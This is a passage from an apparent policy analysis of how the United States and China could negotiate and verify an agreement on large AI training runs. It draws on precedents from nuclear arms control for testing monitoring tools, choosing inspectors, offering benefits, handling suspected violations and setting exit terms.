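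Random inspection fits this rule well because a random draw is about as neutral as a plan can be. Visits prompted by suspicion are harder to authorise. If they needed a criminal search warrant, as chemical challenge inspections do when the owner objects, a judge might refuse one because the only evidence was an unusual power reading, or because the supporting intelligence was too secret to show the court. Congress could set an easier standard for AI, or make access a condition of a licence to run a large cluster. Companies would probably challenge either approach in court.

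Trade secrets raise a separate problem because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that they can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had given regulators data about its pesticides. The court found that the company had a claim for data submitted under a government promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. An AI law should therefore specify from the start what the joint secretariat will receive, so that the government is less exposed to claims and developers know what to keep out of the records.

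Congress would also have to change or work around two existing laws. One makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Under the other, the export-control law, showing controlled technology to a Chinese visitor in the United States can count as an export to China, so a Chinese inspector might need a licence to look inside a server.

### American security agencies

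The Defense Department is expanding its use of AI. On 30 September 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd. Officials building such a command are unlikely to welcome a rule that lets China know when they train a large model. They could ask the president to exempt military sites, and the president might agree, since keeping those sites secret is a reasonable concern. China would then demand the same exemption, and both states could hide forbidden training runs at their exempt sites.

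The US government can also put pressure on companies. Boak reports that the Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that the administration temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Private ownership therefore does not guarantee that a company will resist an order to keep a run secret. Chinese negotiators have as much reason to worry that an American company would obey such an order as American negotiators have to worry that Alibaba would.

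Outside the government, some security specialists doubt that talks can work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued before the September summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue together with "maximum pressure" on chips. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he also thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks. Senators who share his view would probably support the incident channel and oppose anything that relaxed chip controls.

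### Who decides in Beijing

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, formally ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders decide first, and Xi Jinping would almost certainly determine whether China signs. At a world AI forum in 2026 he warned that AI could escape human control, and called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). His interest in monitoring is encouraging, but he was describing how to govern AI, which does not imply that he would accept American monitors.

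The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further on 15 or 16 November. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and it may not signal a change of policy.

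A decision by Xi would still have to pass through a large bureaucracy. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy projects and found that authority was split among many ministries and provinces. Bodies of equal rank could not give each other orders, so officials had to bargain or ask someone more senior to intervene. Xi has since concentrated power in Party commissions, which makes it easier to force a decision. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scientists and other intellectuals also help shape Chinese AI policy, and that officials do not fully control AI companies.

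Xi's attention matters because it could make every agency more likely to cooperate. As a hypothetical example, if six agencies must all cooperate and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six cooperate is about 53% (0.9^6). If a firm order from Xi raised each agency's chance to 99%, the combined chance would rise to about 94%. But the agencies would have to keep cooperating for years, and Xi can't keep track of every data centre himself.

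China's foreign ministry would help negotiate the text. When Trump renamed AI, the ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry could easily offer that courtesy, but like its Soviet counterpart in 1990, it may be unable to promise access to sites that belong to someone else.

### State security and the military

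An article that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September is unusually clear evidence of what his ministry fears. He put threats to the Party's rule first, writing that hostile forces could use foreign models to spread false messages. He also listed attacks on infrastructure, leaks of sensitive data and military competition. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to udn's *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*, which relays a New York Times report.

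Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, reads the article as a statement before the September summit that Beijing would not trade away its control of data or the security of the regime. Catherine Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* notes that Chen also called for global cooperation on risks. Both readings allow for an agreement that counts chips and measures computation, but they leave little room for inspectors who could read users' messages or a model's training data.

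The military answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. In October 2025 the Party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. By the test applied earlier to the Soviet and Russian leaders, the expulsions are good evidence that Xi can dismiss generals, but no evidence that they tell him the truth. Officers who fear dismissal may be more tempted to hide bad news.

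Outsiders do not know how much AI computing the Chinese military has, whether commercial companies train models for it, or who could order a training run to be kept secret. They also cannot see how the top leaders weigh military objections. Parts of the American programme are secret too, but Congress, journalists and the courts give outsiders more chances to find out about them.

### Regulators, local governments and companies

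The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews AI services offered to the public, mainly for security and political content. The industry ministry oversees chips and telecommunications, and the state planning agency helps decide where large data centres go. The example agreement would need information from all three. Unless the leadership put one of them in charge, each could leave it to the others to find an undeclared run.

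Chinese provinces and cities compete for data centres, and many subsidise them. An official who has promised Beijing a busy, advanced site might exaggerate its capacity, while one who tolerated smuggled chips might hide them. Local governments have misled Beijing before. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that officials there had inflated its fiscal figures for years. Beijing could therefore send Washington a declaration that it believes is accurate but that contains false figures.

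Chinese companies have their own reasons to keep their chip inventories secret. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). An exact count could confirm that weakness, which is what Britain feared from inspections between the wars. It could also show which chips a company had bought through smugglers, and the United States could respond by cutting off its suppliers. A company in that position has a strong motive to leave chips off the list, even if Xi has signed an agreement.

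Cooperation is easier when it fixes a company's own problem. In September a Californian security firm, Calif, showed that an attacker could use AI tools to take over an account within seconds on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. Calif told the app's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaw. Thorbecke sees the episode as a reason for hope. It suggests that engineers in the two countries can exchange sensitive warnings, although a software flaw is much less sensitive than a list of chips.

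### Why Beijing objects to slowing down

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, the *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese newspaper, wrote that he had a hidden agenda. It pointed to his proposals to keep advanced American hardware and expertise from China, according to a Newsweek report relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan University professor who supports safety talks, says many Chinese security scholars see them as a trap and ask why Washington would loosen its rules at home if it were sincerely worried. News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reports that many Americans, in turn, believe China is secretly racing towards superintelligence.

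Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said in Hong Kong that development comes first and that general worries do not justify holding it back. But he would accept limits on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to the Russian news site SIA. Other Chinese scientists are more cautious, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argues in an interview with China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), that safety should be the top priority. State media published the interview, so some debate on the subject is allowed, but this does not show how much influence Zeng has.

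The example agreement avoids part of Beijing's objection because it slows nobody down, but it does less to address American chip controls. Li Yan directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreign analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, she supports the two countries notifying each other of major incidents, rehearsing extreme scenarios together and limiting military use. She also insists that healthy competition means not cutting off a rival's supply chain.

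McGuire expects pressure on chips to bring Beijing to serious talks, while Li sees it as a reason talks may fail. The 2022 audit agreement gives McGuire's view some support, although chip controls offer China no comparable reward for complying.

In September 2026, Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, proposed a more modest start, in which the two countries would agree on shared terms for AI risks without exchanging their models' parameters. This would suit developers and security ministries on both sides, and it would help where an incident channel has no definition of an incident. It would not verify anything by itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

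### What might win each actor's consent

All the terms in the last column are inferences, and so are the fears marked "inferred". The other fears come from public statements, which may not reveal an actor's real priorities.

| Actor | Main fear | Term that might answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States** | | |
| President Trump | Falling behind China, or accepting a world regulator | Equal duties in a two-state agreement |
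| Sceptical senators | Chinese cheating (inferred) | Published tests of the monitoring, with penalties set in advance |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Exposure of military work (inferred) | Covered equipment at military sites, but no blanket exemption |
| AI developers | Theft of models and methods (inferred) | Detailed records stay on site and only agreed results leave |
| Data centre owners | Lawsuits from customers and the cost of equipment (inferred) | Legal protection and public funding |
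| **China** | | |
| Party leadership | Threats to Party rule, and rules written in Washington | No access to users' data, and an equal say in the secretariat |
| Foreign ministry | Promising access that others refuse (inferred) | Written consent from the site's controlling agency before signing |
| Technology and internet regulators | Losing authority to a rival agency (inferred) | One named agency in charge of declarations |
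| State security ministry | Foreign spying and hostile use of foreign models | Vetted inspectors, with raw records kept in China |
| Military | Revealing its strength or weakness (inferred) | The same restrictions at American military sites |
| Local governments | Punishment for earlier false reports (inferred) | A period for correcting the first inventory without penalty |
| Companies | Losing suppliers if the inventory reveals smuggled chips (inferred) | An American promise not to use the inventory for sanctions |

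## How can an agreement be built so that each side accepts it?

Officials on both sides would judge an agreement by how it works as well as by what it limits. Negotiators can make acceptance more likely by testing the monitoring before anyone signs and by choosing inspectors both sides can tolerate. They also have to settle what each side gets in return, how to handle a suspected violation and how either side can leave.

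### Testing the monitoring before signing

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows what can happen when technical work comes too late. Negotiators wrote the treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, in five weeks. Ifft, the American team's deputy head, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the team flew to Moscow for what Washington called "technical discussions". Scientists from both sides argued their cases at a blackboard and left the limit to President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev.

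Ratification then took 16 years, partly because the two governments had agreed to wait until ratification to exchange the data that would correct their estimates of the size of each other's tests. They based these estimates on distant seismic signals, which vary with the local rock. An 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965 looked like 300 kilotons when analysts used a formula based on tests in Nevada. American estimates of Soviet tests tended to be too high, and the resulting accusations of cheating held up ratification. In *The politics of verification*, Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine add that the US Air Force's advisers chose only about half the correction that the evidence supported, because they did not want to underestimate a Soviet test.

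Private scientists helped change the argument over verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. By late summer NRDC scientists were running instruments in Kazakhstan. The project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

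The stations weakened the claim that Moscow would never let foreigners monitor a secret site. NRDC says they contributed to a House vote that August to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, though Congress dropped the measure before it became law. Soviet leaders also wanted publicity. In *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project and told its propaganda department to promote it. Because the project was private, it could not guarantee the Soviets equal access in return. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred way of measuring explosions.

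The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX, which used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it was crushed indicated the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union wanted to rely on seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to allow either method in a joint trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In this trial, the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off a nuclear explosion in late summer 1988 while the other measured it.

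At the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. American officials insisted that the test had stayed below the limit, and the excess was within CORRTEX's margin of error. The United States was now asking for the benefit of the doubt that it had refused the Soviet Union. In February 1990 the US government's annual report did not repeat the charge of "likely" Soviet violations, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

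For supporters of a complete test ban, the experiment was also a detour. CORRTEX needs a cable beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed the detour because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. Before the United States and China start joint tests of AI monitoring, they should agree on what they want to learn and when the tests will end.

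The Group of Scientific Experts, created in July 1976, worked more slowly. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session* (1996) records that the group was still meeting in May 1996. Experts from many countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, tested ways to share and analyse seismic data. Diplomats therefore had a partly tested system to discuss when governments opened talks on a complete ban in the 1990s, and their mandate required them to take the group's work into account.

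Hafemeister, who worked on the ratification of several arms treaties, concludes that presenting technical issues early makes them much less politicised at the end. Early technical work does not guarantee ratification, however. Two decades of joint work had produced a design for monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the treaty did not win the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate. The United States signed it in 1996 and the Senate rejected it in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

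*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another. American and Chinese laboratories could repeat this as a joint test with harmless data. Harack warns that the underlying technology may not withstand a serious attack by a great power, so the first tests should not involve anything secret.

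The two countries could also avoid the trap of 1974 by calibrating their tools before ratification. Each would carry out a training run of known size and let the other estimate it. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining independent estimates that are each accurate to within a factor K:

F = K^(1/√Z)

Z is the number of methods, and the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of F. If power readings alone are accurate to within a factor of two, a run of 10^26 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 0.5 to 2 × 10^26. With three equally accurate methods, F falls to 1.5 and the range narrows to between about 0.67 and 1.5 × 10^26. The formula does not apply if the methods share an error, as they would if all three relied on the same false log.

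Some runs made in good faith will still appear to exceed the threshold. The 1974 negotiators expected this and agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would lead to consultations but would not count as violations. An AI agreement could include the same allowance for runs just above the threshold, but not for runs several times larger.

### Who inspects

Two states that make an arms agreement usually inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international body's inspectors about 47% of the time. These bodies also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The figures show what states chose, not necessarily what worked best.

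A rival's inspectors have the strongest motive both to find cheating and to spy. An international body's findings are harder to dismiss as political, but its members may be unwilling to trust it with their secrets, as Iraq was. A joint agency is a third choice. The only one for nuclear material is ABACC, which Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991.

Brazil and Argentina were old rivals, and both developed nuclear technology outside international inspection under military governments. Their engineers were in contact long before their leaders were ready to cooperate. An archival history, *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), describes a 1974 visit by a delegation from Brazil's war college to an Argentine nuclear plant. When Brazil's foreign minister recommended cooperation, President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the memo that it would have to wait until the countries had settled matters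 such as their dispute over the Itaipu dam. They settled that dispute in 1979, and Brazil gave Argentina unofficial support in the 1982 Falklands War. After the war, both militaries worried more about threats from outside the region.

Civilian rule returned to Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The new presidents began to visit each other's sensitive sites, including the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre, while a joint group of experts worked out the inspections. Several groups stood to gain:

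- The civilian governments could bring secret military programmes under closer control.
- The foreign ministries could ease pressure from countries that sold nuclear technology. Argentina's had seen this advantage in 1977, when an American congressman suggested mutual inspections and Brazil dismissed the idea.
- The nuclear agencies could keep their own technology.
- The Brazilian navy could keep its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, because the 1991 agreement explicitly allowed nuclear propulsion.

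The last concession mattered because the navy ran the enrichment programme and could have obstructed inspectors. It also left a problem for later, because submarine fuel is hard to inspect without revealing military secrets.

ABACC's inspectors keep their ordinary jobs in the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear industries, so they understand the equipment they inspect. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that each country's inspectors check the other's plants. In 2020 the agency carried out 114 inspections on an annual budget of about $5 million, which the two countries share equally. An AI inspectorate that cannot match industry salaries could recruit in the same way, but developers would object strongly to being inspected by a competitor's engineer.

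ABACC is hard to copy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016), the rivalry between Brazil and Argentina never became an arms race. The IAEA also joined the system and receives its results, so other countries need not rely on two friendly neighbours to report on each other. The United States and China lack that friendship, and they have no outside inspectorate for AI. The two countries could still adopt ABACC's paired teams and equal funding, and add a few experts from countries that both accept.

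### What each side receives

Inspection is easier to accept when it comes with something the inspected state wants. As the Soviet Union fell apart in late 1991, Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades, American money paid for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines and for guarding nuclear material. American officials could check how the recipients used the equipment they were given, which got the officials into places they would otherwise have struggled to enter.

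This exchange, known as cooperative threat reduction, worked because Russia lacked money and both governments feared theft. It depended on Congress, which for two budget years from 2000 refused to fund construction of a plant for destroying chemical weapons. In 2002 new projects stopped for months because the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was committed to arms control, which was a requirement. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, when it no longer wanted help on those terms.

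A related deal avoided most of these problems. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian bomb-grade uranium, diluted into reactor fuel. Sales to power companies covered most of the cost, so the purchases did not need a new vote every year. The last shipment arrived in 2013, as planned.

The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea relied much more on annual votes in Congress. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and agreed to organise the construction of two power reactors, with a target date of 2003. Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks later, and many of them opposed the deal. The Clinton administration had to ask Congress for oil money every year. Congress provided too little or attached conditions, and shipments often arrived late. The reactors also fell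 years behind schedule.

North Korea used the delays to argue that Washington was breaking its word. But North Korea was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, so late fuel deliveries cannot explain the whole failure. The United States confronted it over enrichment in 2002, the oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The plutonium freeze had lasted eight years.

A benefit that needs a vote every year is unreliable, even if each vote is likely to pass. If each vote has an independent 90% chance of passing, the chance of ten in a row is about 35% (0.9^10). A single vote at the start would keep the chance at 90%. The approved money could go into an account that pays out when inspectors confirm each step, so that neither side has to act first and trust the other to follow.

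The same principle applies to benefits other than money. Under the audit agreement, Chinese companies keep their American listings by default as long as inspectors have access. If Washington offered China export licences in return for monitoring, the licences should continue unless somebody proves a violation. Beijing would reasonably give little weight to licences that Congress had to renew every year.

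### How suspicion is raised and answered

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an automatic trigger that would start an AI inspection without an accusation from a rival. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. ABACC is a partial precedent because, according to the American nuclear-security non-profit NTI, a serious discrepancy in the records can lead to a special inspection.

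The parties would have to write the trigger in advance. Suppose it goes off when a data centre draws five megawatts more than its declared work requires for 48 hours. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, five megawatts could power about 3,300 chips, which would need about 870 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Small faults would therefore not set off the trigger, and one site could not hide a large run. But 20 sites could each hide almost five megawatts, and together their chips could finish the run in about 43 days, so the agreement would need a second trigger for the national total of unexplained power.

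An automatic trigger covers only places that have sensors. A government would still have to make an accusation to challenge an undeclared site, so the agreement needs both automatic triggers and a procedure for challenges. A state might also tamper with its rival's meters to set off false triggers, which is one reason to ask for an explanation before sending a team.

The steps that follow have to fit within the length of a training run. Iran's 24 days for resolving access disputes would use up most of a 30-day run. A hypothetical timetable for AI might be:

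| Time after the trigger | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately | The operator preserves all its records |
| 1 day | Its government offers an explanation |
| 3 days | The joint secretariat checks a sample of the records |
| 7 days | Inspectors enter under managed access |
| 10 days | A panel decides whether the activity broke the rule |

If the trigger needs 48 hours of unusual activity, the panel would decide on day 12, leaving 18 days to stop the run. The penalty could increase with the seriousness of the violation and with repetition. Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending the market access each side gives the other. The agreement could reserve termination for a large, deliberate violation or a refusal to admit inspectors.

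The agreement also needs someone to decide what happened when the two sides disagree. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The two governments could discuss it in a joint commission, but no third party could rule on the dispute, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. An AI agreement could set up a panel with one member from each state and a third from a list that both approved before signing. The panel would rule only on the facts, and the agreement would already specify the penalty.

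Neither great power would easily accept an outsider's casting vote, and the loser could ignore the ruling. But the ruling would still make it harder for the loser to persuade other countries that the charge was invented.

### How the agreement ends

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years. It could be extended once, by up to five years, and the two governments agreed to do so only days before it was due to expire in 2021. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would stay within the limits on weapons. The treaty had no rules for a suspension. The United States began withholding its own data. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

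The limits therefore outlasted the inspections by almost six years. An AI agreement should specify which duties continue if one side suspends the rest. For example, the suspending state might have to keep its meters and records running for 90 days while the panel considers its complaint. The parties should also decide on renewal at least a year before the agreement expires, to leave time to negotiate.

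*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of earlier treaties and proposes terms for a cap on training compute.

| | Length | Renewal | Notice needed to withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | At least until the end of 1936 | Continues until a party gives notice | 2 years |
| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | Unlimited | Not needed | 6 months |
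| **START, 1991** | 15 years | 5 years, if the parties agree | 6 months |
| **New START, 2010** | 10 years | Up to 5 years, if the parties agree | 3 months |
| **Finke's AI proposal** | 5 years | 2 years, if the parties agree | 4 months |

Finke found that none of the treaties in the survey specified what would show that its limits were no longer needed. Under the AI proposal, a new organisation would spend the first five years working out conditions for raising the cap, such as progress in making models safe, and the parties would have to approve them. But a state that wants the cap to end could reject every condition and wait. Finke also acknowledges that developers who expect a limit to expire could spend its last years preparing to expand.

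The four-month notice period is based on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and wants members to be able to leave before it does. But the remaining party needs time to respond to its rival's departure. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

An agreement would be hard to sell in either Washington or Beijing. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States left it in 2002, as was Iran when the United States later left the nuclear deal, and many governments now question American reliability. China would probably want a long notice period for withdrawal, with monitoring in force until the period ends.

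Leaving Daley's rule is less dangerous than leaving a cap. The rule already allows training runs of any size, so its expiry would end the warning without releasing a backlog of larger models. It could therefore renew automatically every two years unless one side gave six months' notice. A government that ended it would then bear the political risk of doing so, whereas New START's limits ended because nobody had agreed to continue them.

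### A worked sequence

The six steps below illustrate how the United States and China could reach the example agreement. They are not a forecast, and neither government has proposed them as a plan. Each entry describes duties that apply equally to both sides.

| Step | What each side reveals | What each side gains | What it can still reverse | What would stop progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
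| **1. Incident notices** | That a serious AI incident has occurred, and whether it is continuing | Time to respond, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | It can stop sending notices | A government hides an incident or uses a notice to embarrass its rival |
| **2. Shared definitions** | How it counts computation and what it would call an incident or a training run | Terms precise enough to check | It can reject the draft | One side insists on wording that exempts its own programmes |
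| **3. Joint tests** | How well its monitoring tools work on harmless models | Measured error rates | It can take its equipment home, but the other side keeps what it learned | A team tries to steal secrets, or the tests have no end date |
| **4. Voluntary declarations** | The site, start date and approximate size of large commercial runs | Warning of its rival's plans | It can stop declaring, but cannot take back earlier declarations | Intelligence contradicts a declaration, or a government uses one to impose sanctions |
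| **5. Limited inspection** | The chip count, power use and layout of one commercial data centre | Evidence that declarations from that site are accurate | It can end the visits, but inspectors will remember what they saw | One side refuses access that it demanded from the other |
| **6. Binding rule** | Agreed records from every covered site, including military ones | Assurance that its rival is declaring large runs at known sites | It can withdraw after giving notice | Congress or the Chinese military refuses consent, or either side expects a decisive lead |

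The two governments have already agreed to set up the channel for step 1, but they have not defined what counts as an incident. They could start with a short list of obvious cases, such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's networks, and improve the definition in step 2.

The disclosures that are hardest to undo come late. Neither side has to give a full list of chips and addresses until step 6, after tests have shown how well the secretariat protects information. Military sites also stay closed until then, and they might never open, as happened with Russia's biological laboratories. To reduce that risk, each side could name one military site before step 5 and have the agency that controls it approve the terms of a visit in writing. If either military refused, both governments would know before opening their commercial sites.

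Each step should be a separate agreement, so that a dispute over inspections does not also shut down the incident channel. The governments would set a test for moving to the next step. After step 3, for instance, they might continue only if each side could estimate the size of the other's calibration runs to within a factor of 1.5. If the tools failed the test, the governments could repair them or settle for declarations without inspection.

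If every step took six months, the binding rule would come after three years. Training would have become more efficient by then, so the parties would have to lower the threshold before the rule took effect or accept that it covered fewer of the models that worried them. They could save up to a year by working on the first three steps at the same time, using temporary definitions for the tests.
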